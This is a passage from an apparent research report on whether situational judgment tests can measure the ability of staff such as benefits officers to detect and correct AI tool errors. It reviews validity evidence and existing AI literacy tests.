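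Splitting up the variation in scores might show whether people differ mainly in how well they read particular situations or in some general quality. In the first case, each person should do well on some scenarios and badly on others, while in the second, the same people should do well throughout. Jackson, LoPilato and colleagues found mostly the second pattern in *The Internal Structure of Situational Judgment Tests Reflects Candidate Main Effects*. According to Olaru and colleagues, the results attributed 48–67% of the variation to general differences between candidates, about 1–3% to situations, and 0–6% to the separate skills that the tests covered. The analysis does not identify the general quality, which could be knowledge, intelligence or skill at taking tests.

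Friede Westring, Oswald and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating Trait and Situational Variance in a Situational Judgment Test*, found nearly the opposite. Schäpers, Mussel and colleagues (2019), in *The role of situations in situational judgment tests*, report that situations explained 43% of the variation in that study on average and traits only 14%. Jackson and colleagues studied tests that employers used to select applicants, whereas Friede Westring and colleagues wrote a test about attitudes to new goals, in which each response to a scenario stood for a different attitude. In such a design, the "situation" share includes anything that ties together a person's answers to one scenario, even a misreading of it, so 43% is not the share of the score that comes from reading situations well.

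### Solving items without the scenario

A more direct method is to remove the scenario. If the score depends on judging the situation, people who can't see it should score little better than chance.

Krumm, Lievens and colleagues, in *How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?*, tried this with a widely used commercial teamwork test of 35 items, each with four options. They randomly assigned 436 students and employees to take either the full test or a version with only the questions and options. Those given the scenarios averaged 20.6 correct answers, and those without them averaged 17.7. Guessing would yield about 8.8, so the group without scenarios beat guessing by three-quarters as much as the group with them.

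Removing the scenario made no statistically significant difference for 46% of the items, or 71% with a strict correction for multiple comparisons. These percentages probably slightly overstate how many items were unaffected, since a study can miss small differences. The average scores do not have this problem.

To test whether teamwork items are unusually easy to answer without the scenarios, Krumm and colleagues gave 552 pilots ten items each on flying decisions, teamwork and integrity. The pilots got 19.7 of the 30 items right with the scenarios and 16.5 without, so about three-quarters of the margin over guessing again remained. Only four of the ten flying items became clearly harder without the scenario, the same number as for teamwork. The researchers also gave the flying items to 190 people with no experience as pilots, who averaged 5.3 out of ten, compared with 6.1 for the pilots.

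The same team asked 40 other people to think aloud while answering teamwork items without scenarios, to find out how they chose their answers. They were right 63% of the time when they considered whether an action is generally effective for a team, and 42% of the time when they didn't. Comparing the options with one another did not significantly change their accuracy. These results fit better with people using general knowledge than with them merely spotting the odd one out.

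Ten teamwork items did become clearly harder without the scenario. Their options tended to make sense only in particular circumstances, such as ways to involve a team when preparing training material in a hurry. The length of the scenario was unrelated to whether an item depended on it, so a developer can't make an item depend more on its scenario just by adding detail.

Schäpers and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other tests and 1,670 people in two studies. Removing the scenarios lowered scores by between 0.18 standard deviations, on a test of personal initiative, and 0.88, on a test of team roles, so SJTs differ in how much they depend on the situation. The researchers had expected people without scenarios to rely more on intelligence and personality, which would have raised the scores' correlations with both, but the correlations did not rise. On one teamwork test, for example,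 the correlation with a reasoning test was 0.29 with scenarios and 0.24 without. This suggests that people draw on much the same qualities either way, although the personality comparisons in the first study involved only about 100 people per group and could have missed a moderate change. Removing the scenarios made scores worse at predicting some narrow outcomes, such as colleagues' ratings of a person's adaptability, but not overall job performance.

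### Asking about the situation itself

The removal studies concern tests that ask only for a response. In *Putting Judging Situations Into Situational Judgment Tests*, Rockstuhl, Ang and colleagues (2015) added a question about the situation. They showed 132 final-year students in Singapore seven videos of difficult encounters between people from different cultures. After each video, the students wrote what the people in it were thinking, feeling and intending, and then what they themselves would do next. Separate pairs of raters marked the two sets of answers.

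Scores for reading the situation and for responding to it correlated at 0.48, or about 0.56 after correction for unreliability. People who read a situation well often proposed a good response, but many did not. At the end of a three-month group project, teammates rated each student's work. These ratings correlated at 0.40 with the score for reading the situation and at 0.44 with the response score. The score for reading the situation explained an additional 4% of the variation in the ratings after accounting for the response score, personality, cognitive ability and experience. Wang and colleagues found a similar result with a test of cooperativeness, where the way people weighed the cues in a scenario improved the prediction of supervisors' ratings.

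So people differ in how well they read situations, and a test can measure this if it includes a question about it. But the skill in the Singapore study was understanding other people, which is very different from finding a contradiction in a benefits file. The question also showed students where to direct their attention, whereas nobody asks an officer what is odd about a file. And test-takers' reading of a situation need not come from the scenario. Wang and colleagues note that in research by Freudenstein and colleagues, how people interpreted the situation predicted their answers even when they saw only the response options.

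### The benefits item without its scenario

Anyone can apply the removal test to the benefits item by covering the scenario and reading the four options. Option A mentions signing a refusal because the tool is rarely wrong. Option B mentions a mismatch and overriding the tool. According to option C, approving the claim makes the decision correct. From these clues, someone who has never seen the file can infer that the tool recommended a refusal and that it was mistaken. They can also identify B as the best answer, because it is the only option that involves both correcting the decision and telling somebody about the fault.

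Cleaner wording would not solve the problem. A fifth option, "Check the file before deciding," would be the best answer whether the tool was right or wrong, and whether or not the test showed the tool's output. An item with that answer measures whether people know they should check, which everyone who has had an hour of training already knows.

*Work-Contextualized Situational Judgment Tests* (Mena Serrano, Walton and colleagues, 2026) includes a real item of this kind, in which a report is due tomorrow and must go through a checklist of possible errors. People rate how likely they are to proofread the report, but they never see it. The item measures how willing people say they are to check, so a careful proofreader who misses half the mistakes can get full marks. The researchers gave workplace items like this one to secondary-school students, some of whom had never had a job. Most of those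 students said they had answered by thinking of school projects, sports teams and the like.

One of the flying items that Krumm and colleagues used is closer to oversight, because it involves a technical fault. The pilot in the scenario notices a warning on an instrument and "correctly deduce[s] the alternator has failed", so the test-taker only has to decide where to land. The item may test that decision well, but it doesn't test whether the test-taker can detect the fault.

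If most people know the rules of good conduct, such items will also do little to separate competent officers from excellent ones. An analysis of UKCAT, an admissions test for British medical schools, found that its SJT was most informative about candidates with below-average judgment. Such a test can help screen out people with poor judgment, but it does not identify those who will find a buried error.

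### An item that requires detection

To measure detection, an item has to include the tool's actual output and the evidence, without indicating whether they agree. For example, an item on Ms Novak's claim could include the tool's one-line recommendation and a twelve-page file. The officer would either sign or object, and would name the page that decided the question, so that a lucky guess is easier to recognise.

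The answer must also vary. If the tool is wrong in every item, people soon learn to object. Suppose that, under the office's rules, people who resign without good reason do not qualify. A developer could then write four versions of the claim, combining two sets of facts with two recommendations:

| What the file shows | Tool recommends refusal | Tool recommends approval |
|---|---|---|
| The employer abolished the post, and Ms Novak did not resign | Object | Sign |
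| Ms Novak resigned without good reason before the employer announced the closure | Sign | Object |

Each officer would see only one version of this claim, along with versions of many others. The employer's letter could appear in all four versions, so finding it would not be enough to judge the claim correctly. An officer who distrusts refusals, or who feels sorry for claimants, would be right half the time, the same as someone who had not opened the files.

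The scoring has to penalise needless objections. A simple rule is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, the same two rates used to calculate sensitivity (d'). Someone who objects to everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, someone who signs everything scores 0 − 0 = 0, and someone who tosses a coin averages 0. An officer who catches eight of ten errors and objects to two of ten correct outputs scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An agency that considers missed errors worse than needless checks could give the hit rate more weight, but objecting to everything would then earn a positive score.

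After officers have signed or objected, the test can show all of them the facts and have them say what they would do next. An officer who overlooked the resignation can still show that they know how to correct and report a fault. Keeping the two scores separate, as in the study by Rockstuhl and colleagues, lets a manager see whether an officer needs practice in reading files or in handling faults.

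At five minutes each, 20 files would take an hour and 40 minutes, compared with perhaps half an hour for 20 ordinary SJT items. The first part has also become a sample of the work itself and is no longer really an SJT.

### Expert agreement and the facts of the case

The two parts also need different scoring keys. Whether Ms Novak resigned is a question of fact, and the developers who create the file know the answer before anyone takes the test. Most SJTs have no answer known in advance and rely on agreement among people.

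Olaru and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a test of dependability. In the first, four psychologists rated how dependable each response was. Their ratings agreed only moderately, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In the second, consensus scoring, an answer earned credit in proportion to the number of test-takers who gave it. Scores from the two methods correlated at about 0.80, but only the expert-based scores were statistically consistent with measuring a single attribute.

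Consensus scoring would be dangerous in a test of oversight because it can score a common mistake as the best answer. If 60 of 100 officers wrongly sign Ms Novak's refusal and 15 choose option B, signing earns 0.60 points and B earns 0.15.

Experts are a safer choice, but they can share a mistake too. In the Greek experiment described earlier, teachers ended up further from a fair grade when they believed an AI had set the mark. A panel of officers with years of experience using a tool that is nearly always right might similarly trust it too much. They might also prefer their office's usual method and mark down a newcomer whose own method works just as well.

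Dropping items on statistical grounds does not remove this risk. Tiffin and Paton (2017), in *Report to the UKCAT board*, note that keeping only the items most closely related to the main attribute could make that test more reliable, but that it was unclear whether this would also make it more valid. In a test made up mostly of conduct items, the few that require close reading may correlate poorly with the rest. Dropping them for that reason would make the test a more consistent measure of conduct rather than of the ability to oversee AI.

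However, developers can't base the whole scoring key on facts. The documents in the file don't show whether an officer should put a doubtful claim on hold or call the employer, but experienced people can reasonably judge that. Developers can use the facts to score whether test takers detect a problem, and a panel's judgment to score how they respond. They should ask the panel for its reasons so that others can challenge them.

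### Deciding to intervene and detecting errors

Situational judgment tests (SJTs) are better suited to measuring the decision to intervene than the detection of errors, largely because the response options make sense only if the test-taker knows what the problem is. The test's author therefore has to describe the problem, so the test-taker doesn't have to notice it. At work, an officer who notices half of an AI tool's errors and deals properly with 90% of those will correct 45% of all the errors. An SJT that starts once the error is in plain view can measure only the 90%.

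Conduct items probably measure detection to some extent, because officers who believe in checking will open more files and so find more errors. But willingness to check doesn't ensure that an officer will spot an error. The Greek teachers' whole task was to review the grade, and many still got it wrong. A developer who wants to use conduct scores as an indirect measure of detection should give the same officers conduct items and real files, and see how closely the two scores correlate.

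The removal studies also prove less than they seem to. People who can answer without a scenario may still read it carefully when they have one, and Krumm and colleagues recorded people's thoughts only in the version without scenarios. But the important question for certification is whether someone who cannot judge the evidence could still get a high score. On the teamwork test, they could. If the scores followed a bell curve, nearly one in five people without the scenarios scored above the average of those who had them.

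The same evidence also counts against SJTs as a test of decisions. If people can pick the best response using general rules alone, their scores do not show that they can judge what a particular case needs. The benefits item has this problem as it stands, because "correct it, record it, report it" is good advice in almost any situation.

Developers can fix this by writing scenarios in which the best response depends on the facts. If the employer's letter is clear, the officer should approve the claim and report the fault. If the letter is undated and Ms Novak's statement does not give her reason for leaving, the officer should ring the employer before deciding. If this is the fourth such mismatch since the morning, the officer should stop relying on the tool for these claims and alert the team at once. When all three scenarios offer the same options, no general rule gives the best answer every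 time. Krumm and colleagues likewise suggest detailed, job-specific scenarios for certification, though they call the idea speculative. Developers can test their items by giving a trial group only the options, then rewrite any item that people solve about as often without the scenario as with it.

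## How well the scores predict behaviour at work

Employers adopted SJTs because people with higher scores tended to do better at their jobs. That finding has held up, though the link is modest and psychologists still disagree about what the scores measure. Across many occupations, SJT scores correlate at about 0.20 with measures of job performance, or 0.26 after correcting for unreliable performance ratings. Those measures are mostly supervisors' general opinions of a person's work rather than counts of errors caught, so the correlations do not apply directly to people who oversee AI.

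### From 0.34 to 0.26

In *Use of situational judgment tests to predict job performance*, McDaniel, Morgeson and colleagues (2001) combined 102 validity coefficients from 10,640 people and estimated a corrected validity of 0.34. The estimate was 0.38 for tests based on a job analysis, a systematic study of what the job involves, and 0.29 for the others.

McDaniel's second meta-analysis, published in 2007, gave a lower estimate of validity, 0.20 observed and 0.26 corrected. *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests* (Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) uses these figures as a benchmark for a simpler format, in which people judge a single described action instead of choosing among several. Across 20 sets of results from 3,685 people, scores on this format correlated with job performance at 0.18 observed and 0.20 corrected. Most of the results came from laboratory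 studies where little depended on the score.

The drop in the corrected correlation from 0.34 to 0.26 seems to come from the studies in the later pool, not from a change in the formula. Psychologists often assume that performance ratings have a reliability of about 0.60. If so, dividing the later observed correlation of 0.20 by the square root of 0.60 gives the corrected 0.26. Multiplying the 0.34 from 2001 by the same square root gives an observed correlation of about 0.26, so the observed correlation also fell, from about 0.26 to 0.20.

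An overall average also mixes tests of different things. In *Situational Judgment Tests: Constructs Assessed and a Meta-Analysis of Their Criterion-Related Validities*, Christian, Edwards and Bradley (2010) therefore sorted SJTs by the attribute they were meant to measure, and found relatively high validities for tests of teamwork and leadership. Surprisingly, the National Research Council reports that tests of interpersonal skills predicted the technical side of job performance (0.25) at least as well as the interpersonal side (0.21), though it does not state whether these figures are corrected. The Council suggests that the outcome measures may need refining as much as the tests do. For example, if supervisors who like an officer's manner also rate the officer's technical work more highly, a test of manners will seem to predict technical skill.

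### Correcting for range restriction

Unreliable ratings can make an observed correlation too low. Range restriction, which occurs when the people in a study differ less from one another than the applicants did, can have the same effect.

Suppose a benefits office gives an SJT to everyone who applies and hires the top-scoring half. The scores have a standard deviation of 10 points among all the applicants but only about 6 among those hired, because the low scorers are gone. A year later, the office finds that the scores of the people it hired correlate at 0.20 with their performance. It has no ratings for the people it turned away, but it can estimate the correlation for the whole group of applicants. If r is the observed correlation and U is the ratio of the two standard deviations (10/6, or 1.67), then:

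corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)) = 0.33 / 1.03 = 0.32

This is a predictive study, because the office tested people first and measured their performance later. A second office runs a concurrent study, giving the test to its current staff. It hired them by interview, before the test existed, so their scores vary almost as much as applicants' scores, with a standard deviation of 9.5. This office also finds a correlation of 0.20. The same formula corrects this only to 0.21, because the spread of scores has narrowed so little. But a researcher who does not know how much applicants' scores would have varied, and uses the first office's ratio instead, will report 0.32 and overstate the validity by half.

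Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say psychologists made this mistake for decades. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* explains the practical consequences of a technical paper they published in 2022. About 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses they examined were concurrent, but the correction ratios came from predictive studies, since only those have data on applicants. They recommend not correcting when there is no sound basis for estimating the restriction. Their revised estimates differ considerably from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's influential 1998 summary. All the figures below are corrected, and the last column gives the value that a method should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

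| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Low end across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| SJT, knowledge instruction | not included | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| SJT, behaviour instruction | not included | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The figure for SJTs stayed at 0.26. Correcting for unreliable ratings accounts for the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.26, so there was no large correction for range restriction to remove. SJTs therefore compare better with cognitive ability tests than they used to, especially since the figure for cognitive ability was only 0.23 (0.16 before correction) in a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century.

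*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the advice against correcting concurrent studies for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can matter in such studies, for instance where the original hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the new test and the employer hired no more than one applicant in ten. They think it implausible that the average study was like that. The disagreement is hard to settle because the simple formula above applies only when employers hire on the test itself. With any other hiring method, the right correction depends on how closely that method is related to the test, which researchers seldom know.

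The methods at the top of the table are specific to a job. For an overseer, a job knowledge test might cover the benefit rules and the tool's known faults, and a work sample would be a set of real files to check. Both have higher average validities than SJTs, although the ranges overlap, and a carefully made SJT could predict performance better than a carelessly made work sample.

### What an SJT adds to other tests

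The National Research Council concludes that adding an SJT to tests of ability and personality improves predictions of performance, but that the gains are "often modest" and depend on the particular test and outcome.

Based on published averages, adding an SJT to a test of cognitive ability would explain about another 3% of the variation in performance, a modest gain. The corrected validities are 0.31 for cognitive ability and 0.26 for an SJT, and the two tests correlate at 0.32 when the SJT uses a knowledge instruction. Together they would correlate with performance at about 0.35.

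Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for combining six predictors of job performance: cognitive ability, conscientiousness, structured interviews, integrity tests, biographical data and an SJT. The structured interview received a weight of 0.39 and the SJT a weight of −0.13. This suggests that an employer with a good structured interview and the other four measures would gain little from adding a typical SJT. The negative weight does not mean that good judgment harms performance, because small negative weights arise easily when predictors overlap and the figures come from different sets of studies.

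The usual comparison is also incomplete for overseers. An agency that already knows how well an officer understands the benefit rules and finds errors in sample files would want to know whether an SJT improves its predictions.

### Evidence from medicine and other health professions

Webster, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Situational judgement test validity for selection*, pooled 50 coefficients from 26 studies of SJTs in the selection of medical students and doctors. The pooled coefficient was 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.39). Webster and colleagues used each coefficient as its study reported it, so some were observed and others corrected. The corrected coefficients were about 0.13 higher, with other features of the studies held constant.

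The individual coefficients ranged from 0.04 to 0.72. An estimated 96.5% of this variation (the I² statistic) reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so 0.32 is a poor guide to how well any one test will predict performance. The stage of training made the clearest difference. Coefficients were about 0.23 higher when the tests were used to select qualified doctors for further training than when they were used to select medical students, again with other features held constant.

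Nearly all of those tests offered fixed options. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* (MacIntosh, Henning and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests in which people write or record their own answers. It pooled 100 effects from 27 studies and found an average observed correlation of 0.22, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28. These values are on the Fisher's z scale, which at this size is almost the same as r. I² was 96%, as high as in the earlier review.

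The difference between 0.32 and 0.22 does not show that fixed options work better. MacIntosh and colleagues point out that nine of the ten largest coefficients in the earlier review came from selection for specialist training, and that in four of those nine the outcome was a score in a simulation at a selection centre. Those four coefficients therefore measure how well one selection test predicted another, often taken at about the same time. However, Webster and colleagues did not find significantly higher coefficients for one-off assessments than for longer periods of training or work, so the choice of outcome may not explain the whole difference.

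MacIntosh and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they classified outcomes by how closely each matched the attributes tested. The average was 0.32 for the 22 outcomes that mostly reflected interpersonal or professional skills, and 0.17 for the 78 in which those skills played a small part, typically because they were mainly academic or technical outcomes. No other feature they examined made a consistent difference.

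Two other findings from medical schools fit this pattern. *Insights into undergraduate medical student selection tools* (Huang, Arianpoor and colleagues, 2024) found that SJTs barely predicted academic results early in the course. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08, compared with about 0.33 for earlier academic achievement. *The operational validity of a video-based situational judgment test* (Lievens, Buyse and Sackett, 2005), a study of 7,197 candidates in Belgium, found that adding an SJT to cognitive tests improved the prediction of grades only where the curriculum included courses on interpersonal skills.

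The 2026 review warrants caution. MacIntosh did it as a salaried scientist at Acuity Insights, which develops a test of this kind for admissions. The other authors report no conflicts of interest. Six of the 27 sources were internal quality reports from training programmes, though their results were similar to those in journals. One of several checks for missing studies would lower the average from 0.22 to 0.16, but the others suggested that no studies were missing.

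More important for AI oversight, only 17 of the 100 outcomes were evaluations of people's performance at work. Another 41 came from selection itself and 28 from courses and examinations. MacIntosh and colleagues excluded measures of purely technical or procedural skill, and Webster and colleagues included only outcomes with an interpersonal element. Neither review could therefore have included a study of how many errors people catch in a file. The findings give some reason to expect that an SJT about reporting faults would predict whether officers report them, but much less reason to expect that it would predict whether officers find them.

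### Following medical students into practice

Most validity studies stop within a year or two, but Lievens and Sackett (2012), in *The Validity of Interpersonal Skills Assessment Via Situational Judgment Tests*, tracked 723 medical students in four cohorts from admission into employment. On admission, the students took a video-based SJT that tested their knowledge of how to behave towards other people. The scores predicted their performance as interns seven years later and as working doctors nine years later, and improved on predictions from cognitive tests.

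Lievens and Sackett also propose an explanation for the prediction, which is that knowing how to treat people leads to treating them well as an intern, and then to treating them well on the job. So the test sampled knowledge that the later work repeatedly called for. Doctors meet patients every day, and supervisors can watch how those meetings go.

An overseer whose tool is nearly always right has far fewer chances to apply what a test covers. One test of interpersonal knowledge still predicted performance after nine years, which is strong evidence that SJTs can measure something lasting. A test of judgment about a particular AI tool might not predict performance for as long, because the tool and its faults might change within a year.

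### The dispute over British doctors' first jobs

Britain used to give new doctors an SJT to help decide where they would work. The Foundation Programme, the first stage of training after medical school, ranked applicants by combining their SJT score with a score for their academic record. Nearly all applicants got a post, but those with a low rank could be sent to a part of the country they didn't want.

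In 2021, Amir Sam and colleagues, who later criticised this use of the test in a medical journal, published a national study of whether either score was associated with later disciplinary action against doctors. Only 65 doctors in their data had faced such action. The SJT had a hazard ratio of 0.84, meaning that among doctors with similar academic records, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 16% lower rate of disciplinary action. This result was not statistically significant. Sam and colleagues maintained that the large overall sample gave the study an acceptable chance of detecting a real effect.

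Sahota, McLachlan and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Evidence-based appraisal of situational judgement tests (revisited)*, calculating that the study had only about a 27% chance of finding a significant result if the true hazard ratio was 0.84. Their arithmetic is correct. Power in such a study depends mainly on the number of disciplined doctors, not on the thousands who were never disciplined. With 65 cases, the confidence interval around 0.84 would run from roughly 0.65 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with either a useful or a useless test. The study would have needed about 280 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

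In a separate argument about the ranking, Sam and colleagues called the test a "randomiser". Sahota and colleagues replied that its reliability was high, at 0.83 to 0.86 in 2023, and that no assessment could put 8,000 candidates in exactly the right order. At a reliability of 0.85, chance typically moves a score by about 0.39 standard deviations. Because scores bunch in the middle, an average candidate with that much luck would rise about 1,200 places out of 8,000. A test this reliable can distinguish strong candidates from weak ones, but the order of similar candidates can still depend largely on chance.

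White students scored higher on average than Black and minority ethnic students, which Sam and colleagues regarded as bias. Sahota and colleagues accepted that the scores differed but argued that the difference could not establish bias without an explanation of its cause.

The Foundation Programme has since replaced the SJT with a system based on applicants' preferences. This is weak evidence about the test's validity, because much of the case against the test was that doctors who will all get a job don't need to be ranked by merit. Sahota and colleagues saw potential in the new system but would still keep an SJT or something similar before graduation, because each year a small number of students score extremely badly and may need help before they start work.

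People on both sides have a stake in the subject. Sahota's co-author Fiona Patterson works for the Work Psychology Group, a consultancy that develops SJTs, and another co-author, Paul Tiffin, also co-wrote the 2020 meta-analysis. Sam co-wrote the 2026 review, which supports using written and recorded SJTs in selection.

### Predicting rare failures

A study with enough cases might still not help an employer identify the people who will fail. Royal, Carpentieri and colleagues (2026), in *PREview scores and applicant conduct indicators*, studied about 77,000 applicants to American medical schools who had taken PREview, an SJT of professional conduct. All the researchers work for the Association of American Medical Colleges, which owns the test. Only 12 of the applicants had a felony conviction, too few for a precise estimate. Another 124 were investigated during the application process, often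 for false or incomplete statements in the application. These 124 scored 1.48 points lower on the test's nine-point scale than applicants with similar academic records, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

This is a large difference by the standards of psychology, but it would be of little use for picking out individuals. Suppose a school rejected everybody who scored 3 or less. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, it would reject only about 50 of the 124 applicants under investigation, along with almost 13,000 others. About one in 250 of those rejected would be under investigation.

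Researchers validating a test for AI overseers would face a similar shortage of failures. The officer described earlier, whose tool makes one mistake in 1,000 claims, encounters only about two errors a year. Suppose officers catch half of the tool's errors on average, and their long-run catch rates typically differ from that average by 15 percentage points. After a year, most of the differences between officers' records would be due to luck, and the records' reliability would be only about 0.17.

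Suppose a test with a reliability of 0.80 measures an ability that correlates at 0.5 with the long-run catch rate. Its scores would correlate with a year's records at only about 0.18. If each officer had met 20 errors, the same test and officers would give a correlation of about 0.36. An agency that validated its test against one year of real errors could easily reject a good test. It could also keep a bad one by arguing that low correlations are to be expected.

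### What supervisors' ratings leave out

Agencies could avoid this shortage by using supervisors' ratings, which exist for every officer. Most research on SJTs relies on such ratings or similar judgments. But Sackett and colleagues complain that studies often don't explain what "overall job performance" included. Some supervisors rated only how well people did their core tasks, while others may have considered helpfulness or misconduct. In some studies, the rating was a single question with no guidance.

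The more serious problem with rating overseers is that a supervisor can't see the errors an officer misses unless somebody complains. Ms Novak may appeal if the officer wrongly refuses her claim, but a claimant whose claim is wrongly approved has no reason to object. The supervisor can see whether the officer clears the queue and gets on with colleagues, and needless objections slow the queue and annoy people. Supervisors who rely on what they see may therefore give the best ratings to officers who sign quickly and seldom object, regardless of how well they can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A test that correlated well with such ratings might be selecting for deference to the tool.

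Correcting for unreliable ratings does not solve this. If a supervisor's opinion takes no account of missed errors, the corrected coefficient doesn't either.

Ratings also describe typical performance, which is how people work over months when nobody is paying them special attention. Maximum performance is what they can do in a short period of full effort. Sackett and colleagues give an example of maximum performance from US Army research in the 1980s, in which soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each step. Observing officers as they review a set of files would show whether they can find errors when they try. An agency would need another measure of whether they still find errors in routine work.

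The most direct measure would be to have a second reviewer check a random sample of finished claims, but the rarity of errors is again a problem. If the agency rechecks 5% of the roughly 2,000 claims that each officer handles in a year, the sample will contain an average of 0.1 errors per officer. With 200 officers, the second reviewers would check 20,000 claims to find about 20 on which the tool had been wrong. That may be enough to estimate roughly how often the office as a whole misses errors, but not to compare officers. To compare them, an agency would have to place known errors among the claims.

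## Tests of judgment about AI built so far

Most existing tests about AI measure what people know about it or how skilled they believe they are. Verí (2026) reviewed 24 empirical publications on such measures in *Beyond AI Literacy*. None contained a validated test of individuals that covered the full set of skills needed to supervise an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself using tools such as email and databases. These skills include giving an agent no more access than the task requires, noticing when new evidence has made an approved plan outdated, and checking independently that the agent did what it reports.

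Verí sorted the content of 20 instruments into four domains and rated how well each instrument covered each domain. An instrument can count in more than one row.

| Domain | What it involves | Instruments with strong coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and use | Knowing what AI can do and applying it | 14 |
| Checking of claims | Looking for sources and missing evidence | 6 |
| Reliance | Dividing work sensibly between oneself and the AI | 1 |
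| Control of agents | Limiting, correcting and stopping what an agent does | 0 |

Verí found nothing about controlling agents in 17 of the 20 instruments. An instrument can also have strong coverage of a skill without anyone observing people use it. The only instrument with strong coverage of reliance is a questionnaire in which students describe how they used the AI after solving a problem with it.

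Verí classified the instruments alone, so another reader might classify some of them differently. Verí started from a 2024 systematic review and added a targeted search up to 17 August 2026, which could have missed recent tests. Verí also drew up the list of agent-control skills, and no study has shown that they form a single competence. Some instruments cover parts of the list.

### Self-rated and tested ability

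An employer probably can't find out how well people understand AI by asking them. Verí pooled three studies in which people rated their own AI literacy and took an objective test. The average correlation between the two was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. At 0.055, about 52 of every 100 people in the top half on self-ratings would also be in the top half on the test, compared with 50 by chance. At the upper end of the interval, about 55 would be.

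This estimate rests on only three correlations, all from one research programme that gave versions of the same self-rating questionnaire to German-speaking adults. The largest study, with 2,131 people, supplies 77% of the weight. Its reported correlation of 0.05 and p-value of 0.11 are not quite consistent, because with that many people the p-value should be about 0.02. Without this study, the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.83, because only two studies remain.

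Even so, a close relationship looks unlikely among people like these. The larger of the two remaining studies, with 514 participants, found a correlation of 0.04, and its data alone give an interval of about −0.05 to 0.13. Correcting for the unreliability of both measures would raise the correlation only to about 0.05. In a separate project with 288 teachers, correlations between parts of a self-rating and parts of a test were somewhat higher, from 0.07 to 0.24.

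People can also misjudge how well they have overseen a particular piece of work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily recognised faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident.

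Some ran only general checks that could not expose the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect but misread it, as an officer might misread the employer's letter in Ms Novak's file. A test that records only whether people checked would credit both groups, and a test that displays an error message would make the defect far too easy to detect.

### The closest instruments

Four projects come closer to testing oversight than a general self-rating does. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of university students' knowledge of generative AI. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) introduces a broader knowledge test for adults, the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS). *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) introduces a questionnaire about people's habits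 and compares their answers with their performance on a fact-checking task. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports the use of scenario questions with people in a US Navy robotics programme.

| Instrument | Format | Main sample | Internal consistency | Performance it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLAT | 20 multiple-choice questions | 355 students | 0.80 | Reading charts with a chatbot's help |
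| AICOS | 51 multiple-choice questions | 514 adults in Germany | 0.83 | A five-question IT quiz |
| AICOS-S, its short form | 12 multiple-choice questions | 2,131 German-speaking adults | 0.71 | Another knowledge test |
| Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale | 13 statements about oneself | 376 and 290 US adults | 0.88 and 0.92 | Judging 12 statements from a chatbot |
| Navy scenario test | Multiple-choice questions on scenarios | 10 people | None given | Three competition tasks |

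### Knowledge of generative AI

A few GLAT questions resemble SJT items. In one, an AI tool summarises a research paper as finding that more screen time is linked to shorter attention spans in children. The test-taker can accept the summary, ask the tool for more detail, compare the summary with the paper, or have a second tool write another summary. In a pilot with 200 students, 72% got the question right.

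Nobody taking the test sees the paper, however, so the question measures whether people know they should check, not whether they would find a mistake. Another GLAT question, about a customer-service chatbot that keeps giving out old company policies, requires more of a decision. The options include updating its data regularly and passing policy questions to staff. An experienced manager might reasonably want both, since updating the data deals with the cause while involving staff protects customers today. These questions cover some of the decisions involved in oversight, but they don't test whether people can detect problems or act on them.

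Jin and colleagues also tested whether GLAT scores predict how well people work with AI. They gave 83 students with healthcare backgrounds charts of nurses' teamwork to interpret, first alone and then, using new data, with a chatbot's help. Among students with similar chart-reading skill, unaided performance and self-rated ChatGPT skill, those who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT averaged 0.22 standard deviations higher on the chatbot-assisted task. Chart-reading skill was a stronger predictor (0.32). Self-rated ChatGPT skill was not a significant predictor, and its estimate was slightly negative.

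This is evidence that a short knowledge test can predict something that a self-rating misses. But the outcome measured was whether people got good answers with a chatbot that the researchers had designed to make few errors, so someone could do well by believing everything it told them. GLAT is also most precise for people somewhat below average, so it is better for finding students who need a course than for identifying the most capable.

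AICOS has even less to do with catching errors. Its "Detect AI" part tests whether people can tell if an application uses AI. AICOS scores correlated at r = 0.42 with the quiz that served as its criterion, but the quiz required IT knowledge and participants took it in the same sitting. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that AICOS measures only knowledge, which is often weakly related to what people do. It does not measure performance on any of the three steps of detecting, deciding and acting.

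The short form adds norms, which show where a person stands among German-speaking adults. According to Verí, the median is 8 correct answers out of 12, and scores of 4 and 11 mark roughly the bottom and top 15%. A benefits office could use the norms to tell whether an officer knows more about AI than most people, but not whether the officer knows enough to oversee an AI system.

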